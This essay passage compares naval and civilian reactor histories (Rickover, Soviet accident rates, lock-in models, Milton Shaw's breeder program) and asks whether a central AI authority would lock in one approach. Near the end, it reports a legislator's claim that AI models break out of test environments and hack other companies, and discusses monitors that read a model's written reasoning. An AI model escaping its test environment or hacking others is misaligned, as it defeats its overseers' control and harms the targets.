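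Lead-bismuth therefore did better than sodium on Rickover's two main worries, the coolant's reaction with water and access for repairs. The Soviet navy still gave it up after trying it in eight ships. This makes it less likely that the United States lost a better submarine by dropping sodium, though it isn't evidence about gas cooling. But eight ships were a small trial compared with the hundreds of water-cooled reactors Soviet engineers could learn from. The first Soviet water-cooled plants were also poor, and the navy replaced the entire reactor compartments of its first two nuclear submarines.

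### Reactor accidents in the two navies

The defenders' best evidence is that American naval reactors have had no known serious accident, while Soviet ones had many. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, collected reports of 61 events on nuclear ships and kept 41 after discarding duplicates and reports that were too vague or hard to believe. Of these, 35 were Soviet or Russian, five American and one French. He also estimated the total years of operation of each country's naval reactors up to 1994.

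| | Soviet Union and Russia | United States, Britain and France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor-years | 7,700 | 4,100 |
| Severe accidents of all kinds | 20 | 3 |
| Nuclear accidents | 16 | 0 |

The United States accounts for 3,600 of the Western reactor-years. If its reactors had had nuclear accidents at the Soviet rate, the expected number would have been

3,600 × 16/7,700 ≈ 7.5.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none when λ are expected is e^(−λ). For λ = 7.5 this is about 1 in 1,800, so luck is a poor explanation for the American record.

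Concealment is a better explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity, and the only American event he lists in a reactor plant is a small coolant leak that the crew repaired at sea. Even if the Navy had hidden two nuclear accidents, its accident rate would have been only about a quarter of the Soviet rate.

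The difference cannot be mainly due to the coolant, because most Soviet nuclear submarines were water-cooled too. The first, K-3, went to sea in July 1958 with two pressurized-water reactors (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006, *Russian Nuclear Power Plants for Marine Applications*). The Soviet Union built 245 nuclear submarines between 1950 and 1994, by Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues' count, and the eight cooled by liquid metal were about 3 percent of them.

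Four of the sixteen Soviet nuclear accidents happened in liquid-metal reactors. If we leave these out but keep all the reactor-years, the expected number of American accidents at the Soviet rate falls to 5.6, and the chance of having none is still only about 1 in 270. The two navies' fleets therefore differed greatly in safety even when both used water as the coolant.

Ølgaard's details point to design standards and working practices as causes, and a central technical authority can control both through its rules, inspections and training. Five of the accidents were runaway chain reactions that happened while the reactor was shut down, during refueling, work on the control rods or a pressure test. He attributes them to human error and poor instruments. Several other accidents happened in early plants with little emergency cooling.

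The coolant did matter within the Soviet fleet. The eight liquid-metal submarines had four nuclear accidents, about ten times as many per ship as the rest of the fleet, which had twelve. The numbers are small, and the liquid-metal ships were newer in design. In three of the four accidents the coolant froze, which can ruin a reactor without releasing much radioactivity. Even so, this is a poor record for a coolant that was supposed to be safer.

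The American advantage was smaller in accidents that didn't involve the reactor. For severe accidents of all kinds, the Soviet rate was only three or four times the Western one. The United States lost two nuclear submarines at sea, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. Ølgaard links Thresher's loss to a seawater leak and Scorpion's, less certainly, to a defective weapon. Neither cause is certain, but the pattern supports the defenders' case, because the safety record was best for the reactors, where Naval Reactors had the most authority.

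It is harder to tell how much of that record came from central control itself. *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, credits standardized plants, careful maintenance and good training. But the Soviet program was centralized too. The Council of Ministers issued decrees on submarine designs, and one scientist, Anatoly Alexandrov, was in charge of all the nuclear submarine work. The comparison is therefore between two centralized programs, one with much stricter standards, and doesn't show how a navy with several independent reactor offices would have done.

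We can learn very little about which kind of organization works best from the British and French submarine records up to 1994. Neither country has reported a nuclear accident on its submarines, but by then they had only about 500 reactor-years between them. At the Soviet rate, we would expect one accident in that time, and the chance of having none would be about 35 percent.

### What reactor cores cost

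The clearest figures on cost are for the fuel in Nautilus. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the first core cost $4 million and took the ship 62,000 miles. The third cost about $3 million and took it about 140,000 miles. Dividing the price by the distance gives

first core: $4,000,000 / 62,000 miles ≈ $65 a mile

third core: $3,000,000 / 140,000 miles ≈ $21 a mile.

The cost per mile fell by two thirds in a few years, although differences in the ship's speed may explain some of the drop. *Modern Propulsion Part 4* (2021), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, says that the first nuclear submarines needed new fuel about every two years, while the newest American ones can run for more than 30 years on their original core. Naval Reactors improved its fuel even though it stayed with one coolant. We can't tell whether the fuel for a sodium plant would have improved as quickly, because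 the Navy stopped using sodium reactors after one ship.

The size of the plant could matter more than the price of its fuel. Some officers thought a smaller plant would save $25 million on the radar picket submarine, which had two reactors. That is about one and a half times what the whole plant in Nautilus had cost. Fuel for Nautilus's third core cost $43 a mile less than fuel for its first. At that rate, a submarine would have to travel about 580,000 miles to save $25 million, roughly four times as far as Nautilus went on its third core.

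If the officers were right, Rickover's preference for the larger plant was expensive. But their $25 million figure was an estimate for a ship that nobody built, so Rickover's warning about paper designs applies to it. The larger plant also served his wider plans for Knolls. The figure is better evidence of what that one decision cost than of what it cost to have a single office make it.

### The cost of nuclear ships and the cost of control

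Comparisons of nuclear and conventional surface ships usually find that nuclear ships cost more. The blog Naval Gazing gives an estimate from around 1980 of $1.2 billion for a nuclear cruiser with the Aegis air-defense system, against $800 million for a conventional one. The nuclear figure was for the first ship of a class, which always costs more than later ones. Naval Gazing estimates that later ships would have cost about $1 billion, which reduces the premium from 50 percent to 25 percent.

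Whether the premium is worth paying depends on fuel. Ignoring interest and changes in price over time, a nuclear ship breaks even when

price of oil per barrel = extra lifetime cost of the nuclear ship, apart from oil / barrels saved.

A nuclear ship that spends more time at sea, or uses more power, saves more oil and breaks even at a lower oil price. For the late 2000s, the blog gives an extra purchase cost of $600 million to $800 million and a break-even price of around $150 a barrel, depending on how the navy used the ship. In the comments, the blogger cites another study that put the break-even price at $70 to $225 a barrel.

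The Congressional Budget Office made a similar comparison in 2011. It assumed that oil would start at $86 a barrel and rise about 1 percent a year faster than inflation. It estimated that a fleet of nuclear destroyers would cost 19 percent more over its lifetime than a conventional one. For large amphibious assault ships, the difference was 4 percent.

None of these figures measures the cost of central control. A nuclear ship needs a reactor, shielding, enriched uranium and a specially trained crew no matter who approves the design. Some of the extra cost may come from Naval Reactors' strict standards, and some of that spending may be what prevents accidents. Comparisons with oil-burning ships can't show how large either share is, because those ships have neither a reactor nor Naval Reactors' oversight.

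By 2021, according to the blog, the United States had no suitable reactor for a surface ship under 20,000 tons, even though it had put nuclear power in much smaller ships in the 1960s. The Navy had stopped ordering nuclear cruisers to save money, which left Naval Reactors with no customer for a small surface-ship reactor. Critics might also blame the office's rejection of lighter plants.

The most useful comparison would be between nuclear ships of similar power and quality whose reactors came from different organizations. American and French submarines are one possible pair, since France developed its own water-cooled reactors. A fair study would need to include the full cost of each plant, including research, fuel, repairs and crew training, and adjust for wages, secrecy and the number of ships built. It would also need to count accidents and days out of service, because a cheaper reactor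 is less valuable if it keeps the submarine in port.

Rickover rejected alternating-current electric drive as too complex, but the Soviet and French navies used it successfully. This is a better example of a missed opportunity than the Alfa's reactor, although it concerns the machinery that turns the propeller, not the reactor. To show the same for a reactor, critics would need a plant that another navy kept in service and that was cheaper or performed better than the American one without being less safe. The Alfa was faster than American submarines, but it doesn't meet that test.

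## Whether central control or early experience causes lock-in

Water-cooled reactors also took over civilian nuclear power, where no office like Naval Reactors decided what customers could buy. American power companies placed nearly all their reactor orders between 1963 and 1975, and every US plant still running uses ordinary water. If a market with dozens of buyers can settle on one kind of reactor, lock-in doesn't need a central technical authority. Economists' models explain how this can happen and give some idea of what an authority could do about it.

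### How early buyers can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the best-known model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get well ahead, it becomes more sensible for other drivers to choose it, and soon everyone does. The winning side need not be the better one, because a small chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first day, might determine which side gets ahead.

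In the model itself, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they come in random order. For each buyer,

value of A = own liking for A + r × (number of buyers who have already chosen A)

and the same goes for B. When r is positive, each adoption makes the next one more attractive, which economists call increasing returns. One source of these is experience, because builders find a machine's faults by using it and later versions work better. Another is compatibility. As the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out, a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

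Suppose the buyers who prefer B will take A anyway once A is ten adoptions ahead, and the other way round. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, as if somebody were tossing a coin. Once it reaches ten, both kinds of buyer choose the leader and the lead can only grow. If A is ahead by d adoptions, its chance of winning in the end is

P(A wins) = (10 + d) / 20.

A therefore starts with a 50 percent chance, which rises to 70 percent if luck puts it four ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online version of the model, treats this as a gambler's ruin problem. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, the effect of early luck fades and the two share the market. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive in this way because developers use the best dam sites first.

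Helping the better technology early is also much cheaper than helping it late. Suppose all buyers are alike and choose between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 8 and gains 3. Everyone takes A, which is worth 15 after five adoptions, though B would have been worth 23 if the first five buyers had taken it. A payment of slightly more than 2 would have persuaded the first buyer to start with B. By the sixth buyer, moving the market to B would take payments totaling more than 12, spread over three buyers. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) published a later version of the model and concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily undo lock-in.

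Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B could sell the first few units at a loss and make the money back later, so lock-in to a worse technology should be less common when someone owns the better one.

### Choosing after a few trials

The buyers in Arthur's model know exactly how good both technologies are when they choose, but nobody knew this about reactors in the 1950s. Another economist, Robin Cowan, took up this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987). He used the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem named after the slot machine, in which a player chooses among several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. With each pull, the player wins or loses money and learns something about that arm.

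Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the true success rate is 70 percent for sodium reactors and 60 percent for water reactors. An office tries each type once, then always builds the one with the better success rate so far.

| Sodium trial | Water trial | Chance | Better record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | neither |
| succeeds | fails | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | sodium |
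| fails | succeeds | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | water |
| fails | fails | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | neither |

In 18 percent of histories, sodium fails, water succeeds, and the office never tries sodium again. Sodium's recorded success rate therefore stays at zero. Water's rate will drift down toward 60 percent, but it can't reach zero after one success, so water always looks better. The office never learns that it can expect ten more failures per hundred reactors with water than with sodium.

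A few more trials don't help much. With two trials of each type, the chance that water has the better record rises to 23 percent, because ties become rarer. With a hundred trials of each, it is still about 6 percent, and no navy can build two hundred reactors to choose between two types.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results of this kind, for people who each consider only their own next choice. People who will make several choices have more reason to experiment, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) found that this is not enough. It studied a long line of people who each make a few choices for their own benefit and can see all earlier results. There is always some chance that the group gives up on the better option early, so somebody outside it has to pay for experiments.

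American power companies were in much the same position. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) report in *Innovation Pathway Study*, written for the Department of Energy, that about half of the companies that bought reactors bought only one, and another quarter bought two. A company that needs one power station has little reason to try an unfamiliar reactor so that other companies can learn from it.

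Following the best record sometimes works. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) explains that it works when a result for one option also reveals something about the other. If the office knew that the two success rates added up to 130 percent, it could learn that sodium was better by building only water reactors. In practice, engineers would learn almost nothing about sodium from a water plant that runs well. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports simulations in which following the best record beat a standard method of exploring, though exploring did better when the number of trials was large. An office that needs a working submarine within a few years may therefore be right not to explore much.

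In his thesis, Cowan models a central authority that controls every adoption and plans ahead. He found that it does better than a free market, measured by the expected value of all future adoptions, because it can run a trial that mostly benefits later users. But even this authority cannot be sure of avoiding the worse technology.

The toy example shows why. A simple way to estimate a success rate from very few trials is

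(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

which gives sodium 1/3 and water 2/3 after one failure and one success. If a second sodium reactor worked, sodium's estimate would rise only to 1/2, so that trial could not change the decision. Sodium would need four successes in a row to overtake water, at 5/7. The true chance of that is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, and on the authority's own estimates it is only 1 in 15. An authority could reasonably decide that four more reactors were too much to pay for that chance, and it would end up with the worse technology without having made a mistake.

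Learning from use makes this worse. The technology that Cowan's central authority chooses keeps improving while the other does not, so the authority eventually knows that it has finished with that other one. Without learning, it would never know this. His simulations suggest that stronger learning brings lock-in sooner and makes the worse technology more likely to win.

Few trials and a habit of building on whatever has worked are therefore enough to cause lock-in, with or without a central authority. A market is more prone to lock-in because each buyer has little reason to experiment. An authority can pay for more trials, which raises the expected value of the outcome and also lowers the chance of picking the worse technology, although the two are not quite the same. But it can also stop everyone from running the trials that might correct its choice.

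### How water took the civilian market

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) later used these ideas to explain the history of nuclear power. Cowan argued that water-cooled reactors won the civilian market largely because the US Navy had adopted them early and developed them heavily. They were entrenched by the time other types were ready to compete.

The Navy had a large lead. By the end of 1960, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building another 33. Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. The first civilian plant, Shippingport, was effectively a naval project. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to do more research before building it but lost the argument.

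The two companies then sold their reactors cheaply. In 1963 a New Jersey power company ordered a 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, from General Electric at a fixed price. The power company expected the plant to produce electricity at 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan says was 60 percent below the Commission's figure from the year before. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes such reactors as loss leaders. General Electric and Westinghouse took fixed-price orders for 14 plants and lost a lot of money on them. Power companies still ordered another 44 plants in the year and a half after the two manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices.

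Arthur's model leaves out this tactic of selling at a loss to win the market. It might have helped a better technology catch up, but the two companies used it for the one that was already ahead.

Europe also turned to water reactors. France had its own gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor and hoped to spread it through Euratom, the European nuclear agency, but the American government subsidized only reactor types tested in the United States. Cowan argues that when Europeans began to give up their own designs, American power companies took it as a sign that water reactors were good, and the many American orders that followed reassured the Europeans.

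Gas cooling also had an early lead, which doesn't easily fit the simplest version of Arthur's model. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, partly because they were good at making plutonium for weapons. A forecast based on the number of civilian plants would have been wrong because it missed water cooling's lead in ships, trained engineers and, above all, American money.

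It is also unclear how much water reactors improved with use. Cowan cites an estimate that finishing the first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that finishing the second cut it by another 4 percent. The third plant would then cost about 84 percent as much as the first. If a rival design's first plant cost 10 percent less than the first water plant, it would still cost 6 or 7 percent more than the third water plant, so even a small head start could make a better design look worse.

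But Gillespie and colleagues found that American plants became more expensive and slower to build throughout the period. Plants completed after 1975 took, on average, more than twice as long to build as earlier ones. Later plants were also bigger and faced stricter safety rules, so builders may still have been learning. Even so, nobody choosing a reactor in the late 1970s would have seen the falling costs assumed in the model.

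Most buyers had not waited for that experience. By the time the first full-size commercial plants started up, power companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of water-cooled capacity. In 1968 the largest water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Cowan takes these two figures from an earlier history of water reactors, which argued that companies relied more on the manufacturers' promises than on results. Water's good reputation came mainly from early experience with ships and small plants, and the fixed prices persuaded buyers to trust that reputation for reactors more than four times as large.

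### Whether water was the worse reactor

Lock-in does harm only if the winner is worse than an alternative. Cowan calls a technology superior if it would bring the greatest net benefit as the sole survivor. That is the right definition, but nobody can observe whether a technology meets it, because that depends on how good each loser would have become with the same money and number of plants as the winner.

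His evidence is therefore indirect. Reactors that use heavy water, in which most of the hydrogen is a heavier isotope, delivered more of their possible output (a higher "load factor") than reactors that use ordinary water. He admits that the figures don't allow for differences in regulation. When he averages by country instead of by plant, ordinary-water reactors do much better, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but heavy-water reactors stay ahead. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had also run very reliably since the mid-1980s.

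The early cost estimates did not favor the rivals. A 1954 summary of design studies, which Cowan cites, gives these figures for electricity:

| Reactor | Mills per kilowatt-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Boiling water | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurized water | 6.8 |
| Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | 10.3 |

The compiler warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. All of these were what Rickover called paper reactors, so the studies could not show which was best.

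Gillespie and colleagues explain the result more simply. They say that the alternatives failed because water was cheaper and more reliable in the Commission's own test reactors and demonstration plants. From 1955, the Commission subsidized power companies that were willing to try new reactors at a working scale, and their table lists 13 completed plants. (One of the water plants, Dresden, left the program and went ahead on private money.)

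| Type | Plants completed |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary water | 8 |
| Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | 1 (Hallam) |
| Sodium-cooled fast breeder | 1 (Fermi) |
| Organic liquid | 1 (Piqua) |
| Heavy water | 1 (Carolinas-Virginia) |
| Gas-cooled | 1 (Peach Bottom) |

None of the five alternatives led to a successful line of American plants, and Fermi never entered commercial operation because of its safety and technical problems. This is real evidence against them. But the program gave each alternative only one trial, as in the toy example. Pathfinder, one of the water plants, did as badly as Fermi. The superheater built into its reactor proved too difficult, and the plant never entered commercial operation. Buyers had seven other water plants to judge by, while a company interested in organic cooling had only Piqua.

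These failures also probably came too late to decide the matter. In August 1962 the Commission opened a last round of subsidies for large plants that used "proven technologies", which in practice meant water. It completed Hallam that year, and Piqua and Fermi in 1963, so it could not yet have known how they would perform. The order for Oyster Creek also came in 1963. The Commission did have results from smaller experimental reactors, which had used sodium, heavy water, organic liquids and fuel dissolved in water. Still, the full-scale failures mostly confirmed a preference it already had.

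On this evidence, water may well have been the best choice available in 1963, but we can't tell whether it would have stayed the best if eight plants of another type had been built. The only fair test would have been to build several plants of one rival type, correcting the faults of each in the next. Canada came closest to this with its heavy-water reactors, and Britain did something similar with gas-cooled ones. Each government supported its own national design, so several national authorities kept more designs in development than the American market did.

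Water's advantage later came partly from operating experience and licensing rules. In 1992 the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* reviewed ten advanced designs, of which eight used ordinary or heavy water. American utilities wanted their next water reactors to be "simple, rugged, no prototype required". That was reasonable for a technology with thousands of reactor-years of operation, but a sodium or gas reactor could hardly have met the same standard. Lindberg adds that American licensing rules also developed around water reactors.

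Lindberg takes from Cowan's later work the idea that a crisis in the dominant technology, new regulation, or a niche market where a rival can get started could each end lock-in. He doubts that a crisis would help, because people who lost faith in water reactors would probably give up nuclear power altogether. He thinks a niche such as industrial heat or waste management is more promising. The Navy was once such a niche for water reactors. It bought them for reasons that had little to do with the price of electricity, and it paid for the experience that civilian plants later drew on.

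### Milton Shaw's breeder program

In the second half of the 1960s, Milton Shaw deliberately narrowed the field. Shaw, a former aide to Rickover, had taken over the Commission's division for developing civilian reactors in late 1964. He believed as firmly as Rickover in preventing accidents through good engineering, strict quality control and backup equipment.

Idaho National Laboratory's history suggests that Shaw had some reason to tighten control. A new test reactor at its site was in trouble when he arrived. Somebody had over-pressurized a large coolant pipe, and replacing it took a year and cost millions of dollars. Workers then found that all sixteen drive units for the control cylinders were installed backwards. Shaw also thought that the Commission's laboratories were duplicating each other's work, and important commissioners and members of Congress agreed with him.

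The main critical account is Rofer's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015). She was a young employee in the reactor division of the Commission's Los Alamos laboratory when the laboratory suddenly dissolved the division, so she saw some of these events herself and was harmed by them. She says from about 1968 Shaw put all his division's resources into one design, a sodium-cooled fast breeder. Research on other reactors ended, and safety research shrank and later stopped.

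Officials expected demand for electricity to keep growing and uranium to run short, which favored a breeder, and sodium suited a breeder because it hardly slows neutrons. But sodium had a poor record. It had caused trouble at sea, and in 1966 a blocked coolant channel partly melted the core of the sodium-cooled Fermi plant. So Shaw backed sodium because of a forecast about fuel, whereas the chooser in the toy example follows the best record.

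The forecast was wrong because prospectors found more uranium and the growth in demand for electricity slowed sharply after 1975. People also became more worried that plutonium from breeders would end up in weapons. The program ran late and over budget, and the prototype planned for Clinch River, Tennessee, was never built. Rofer notes that France, Russia, China and Japan later ran large sodium-cooled breeders or similar fast reactors, so the design was at least possible.

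Safety research on water reactors suffered most. If a big coolant pipe breaks, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt the fuel. In 1963 Phillips, the contractor at the Idaho site, began a $19.4 million program to find out what would happen. It planned to build a 50-megawatt reactor, break an 18-inch coolant pipe on purpose, hold back the emergency water and watch the fuel melt, probably in the winter of 1968.

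Shaw stopped the project when about a tenth of the work was done, because he feared that substandard parts would make the results meaningless and wanted to start again to a higher standard. The project then lacked clear direction while officials argued about whether to study meltdowns or prevent them. Shaw thought it was a waste to study an accident in detail when good engineering would prevent it. The original experiment lost support, and the Commission's safety regulators, who needed the results to judge new plants, had no research budget of their own.

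Nuclear Green's *Milton Shaw Part II* (2008), a blog post by the son of an Oak Ridge chemist, accuses Shaw of treating water reactors as a mature technology and their safety as settled. The post is hostile and its account of his motives is secondhand, but the history of the Oak Ridge laboratory supports its main point. Shaw's view was easier to defend for submarines, because Rickover tested most new plants in a prototype on land. Nobody had comparable evidence for the civilian reactors, because companies were selling ones several times larger than any they had run for a year.

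Parts of Rofer's account need correcting. She says construction of the Fermi reactor began in 1963, but Gillespie and colleagues give that as the year it was completed. She also makes the narrowing of reactor designs sound more complete than it was. A helium-cooled reactor at Los Alamos started up in 1969, and the Commission kept paying for Rickover's water-cooled breeder at Shippingport.

Some safety research survived too. Engineers in Idaho built a simulated reactor to study how water behaves when a pipe bursts, and wrote computer programs to predict whether backup cooling would work. They loaded fuel into another large safety reactor in 1972. Rofer's claim that the lost research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima is therefore hard to assess. Both involved a loss of cooling, but she doesn't trace any fix that either plant lacked to an experiment that Shaw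 canceled.

It is also uncertain how much of the decision was Shaw's own. Rofer thinks the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and most of the other commissioners probably approved it, but she says a full answer would need research in the archives. The minutes of the commissioners' meetings might show whether anybody argued for keeping a second design.

### Why the method did worse there

Rofer gives two main reasons why Rickover's method failed when Shaw applied it to the breeder. The breeder involved more unknowns than the naval reactors, and the national laboratories had a different culture from Bettis and Knolls. The national laboratories were used to working out their programs in consultation with the Commission, with room for exploratory projects. Albert Crewe, the director of Argonne, responded to Shaw's initiatives in 1967 by saying that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build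 submarines but to produce knowledge."

The Idaho history describes how the change affected the staff. Charles Rice, the president of the company that ran much of the site, told a congressman that safety had once depended on experienced people who each knew what to do. In less than a year, a system of fixed procedures and repeated reviews replaced that reliance on individual experience. Such a system is good at catching mistakes like control drives installed backwards, but it suits research less well, because researchers have to change their plans when a result surprises them. Some scientists came to believe that managers were getting rid of anyone who disagreed with the official view, and the layoffs went on into 1971.

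Culture can't be the whole explanation, because Knolls had also been a research laboratory, and Rickover eventually made it build good reactors. The bigger difference is that Shaw copied Rickover's control more closely than his practice of developing designs in parallel. Rickover dropped sodium only after running a full-size sodium reactor, while Shaw gave up the alternatives before he had a full-size breeder. When the case for breeders weakened, Shaw's division had no alternative far enough along to turn to.

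Rickover's reactors also had steadier demand. A submarine that could stay underwater for weeks was valuable regardless of the price of uranium, while a breeder made sense only if uranium became expensive. More technical control could not have protected Shaw from the risk that uranium would stay cheap, but a second or third design might have.

Shaw's program came too late to explain why water-cooled reactors dominated the civilian market. General Electric and Westinghouse had sold their fixed-price plants by the middle of 1966, and dozens of other orders followed before he narrowed the research. He probably did make it harder for other designs to displace water-cooled reactors. Those cooled by gas or molten salt were the most likely to compete after 1970, but they lost most of their government support just as the construction costs of water-cooled plants were rising.

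## Whether a central authority over AI companies would fix one approach

The United States has no central technical authority for AI. A full version of such an authority would treat companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much as Rickover treated Westinghouse and General Electric. The companies would stay private and do the work under contract, and government engineers would approve or reject their designs.

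A central authority over AI companies is less drastic than merging them into one government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project have a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. A merged project would try several approaches only if its leaders wanted to. Separate companies can each try a different approach, unless the authority stops them or they all choose the same one.

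### What people want from Rickover

Most people who cite Rickover as a model for AI admire his speed. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI as urgently as the Navy had adopted nuclear power, with its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center acting as "the whip". Work granted that "one thousand flowers blooming will work over time" but thought it would take too long, and he was willing to give up some variety to get results sooner.

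Hilger (2018), also writing about military AI, draws a lesson from the order of Rickover's work. Rickover started with a submarine reactor, although many people advised a land-based one, so the industry solved the hardest problem first and could then move on to larger, simpler plants.

In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez pay more attention to safety. They want a Navy office to build AI weapons under one accountable leader, who would draw powers from a second organization, as Rickover did from the Atomic Energy Commission. Accountable military staff, rather than the companies that build the weapons, would oversee them. But they expect private companies to keep leading AI research, so the office would control what the Navy uses but not the industry's methods.

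In May 2026, Mike Hewitt, the chief executive of IP3, called for a "Rickover Plan", which is mainly about supply. *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission* (Hermann, 2026) summarizes the plan for IP3 as long-term national investment in computing, energy, chips and training. IP3 may well have a commercial interest in this. Despite the paper's title, the plan need not limit AI companies to one approach, since a power station or a chip factory can serve many kinds of model.

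Rickover's use of resident engineers is the part of his method that AI proposals come closest to copying. In *Rickover's Lessons*, Yang describes how Rickover hired technical experts and stationed them at contractors' sites to report problems directly to him. He worried that they would start to side with the contractors, and told one of them, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs." Yang is writing about industrial policy and does not suggest placing resident engineers at AI companies, but others now do.

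### The nearest proposals in Washington

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies that build the most capable models. Three members of the House released an outline in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed by early December. In the press release announcing the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the models would have to meet government standards.

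Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent organizations. None of the three bills is law. The table compares them with Naval Reactors and an executive order already in force.

| | Who tests | Power to stop a design or model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naval Reactors, 1950s | contractors' laboratories, under the office's direction | office approves designs before contractors place orders |
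| SAFE AI Act draft | government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | independent organizations | no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organizations | government can block dangerous models |
| Executive Order 14409 | national security agencies | none on paper, since companies take part voluntarily |

Under all of these proposals, oversight would come later in the process than Rickover's did. An AI evaluator would mostly judge models that companies had already trained by whatever method they chose.

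One provision of the SAFE draft applies earlier, while models are being developed. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict how companies build models, which is much closer to what Naval Reactors did.

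The executive order has drawn a criticism that critics of Naval Reactors would recognize. It asks developers to show the government certain powerful models ("covered frontier models") up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified benchmarks for which models count, then makes the final decision alone. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that no outsider with technical knowledge can catch an error. Companies can't see the benchmarks either, so they can't tell whether the agency treats them all alike.

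The memo suggests that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests, while the NSA director keeps the final decision. This would help with mistakes in the tests, but less with mistakes in the benchmarks, because the same agencies would still write the benchmarks and the centers would depend on the Defense Department for money. It would be a bit like asking Bettis to check Naval Reactors, which funds it.

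Other proposals borrow from nuclear oversight more openly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and require safeguards for each level. It would also station examiners inside the companies, citing the Pentagon staff who work in weapons contractors' plants. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in asking the Senate for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits.

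Supervisors can have strong powers without choosing the method. Those proposed in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* would have wide rights to information, and perhaps the power to delay, change or undo the release of a model. But according to the article, they would probably have little interest in training algorithms, which companies guard closely. Rickover's engineers would not usually have been so uninterested in technical methods. The proposal therefore suggests that AI supervision could copy the navy's resident engineers without copying its control over design.

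### How an authority could narrow the field

An authority has to decide what counts as safe enough. Its staff will then learn how to apply that decision, and its officials will defend it in public. They will tend to go on defending it, as Naval Reactors did with water cooling. This is an inference from the Navy's experience, because no AI authority has existed long enough to show the same pattern.

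A standard can also favor one design without mentioning it. Evaluators might decide, for example, that a safe model must write out its reasoning in words so that a monitor can read it. A company whose model reasons in some other way would then have to convince the government both that its model is safe and that the test is wrong. Most companies would find it easier to build a model that suits the test.

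Forethought, a research group, says in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging all Western AGI work into one project could reduce innovation and that the central project would probably be more bureaucratic. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect. It thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power, but it is very unsure.

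An authority over separate AI companies would bring the bureaucracy of central control, since every company would have to deal with the same office, but it would not eliminate rival teams. Forethought thinks competitors have useful reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. An authority that kept the companies separate would preserve these benefits, so long as it let them disagree with it.

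Some people expect centralization to slow AI down a great deal, and point to fusion research as an example. They say scientists were running many different fusion projects in the 1960s and learning quickly. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, which holds hot fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. On this view, a much better design may exist that nobody had the money to find.

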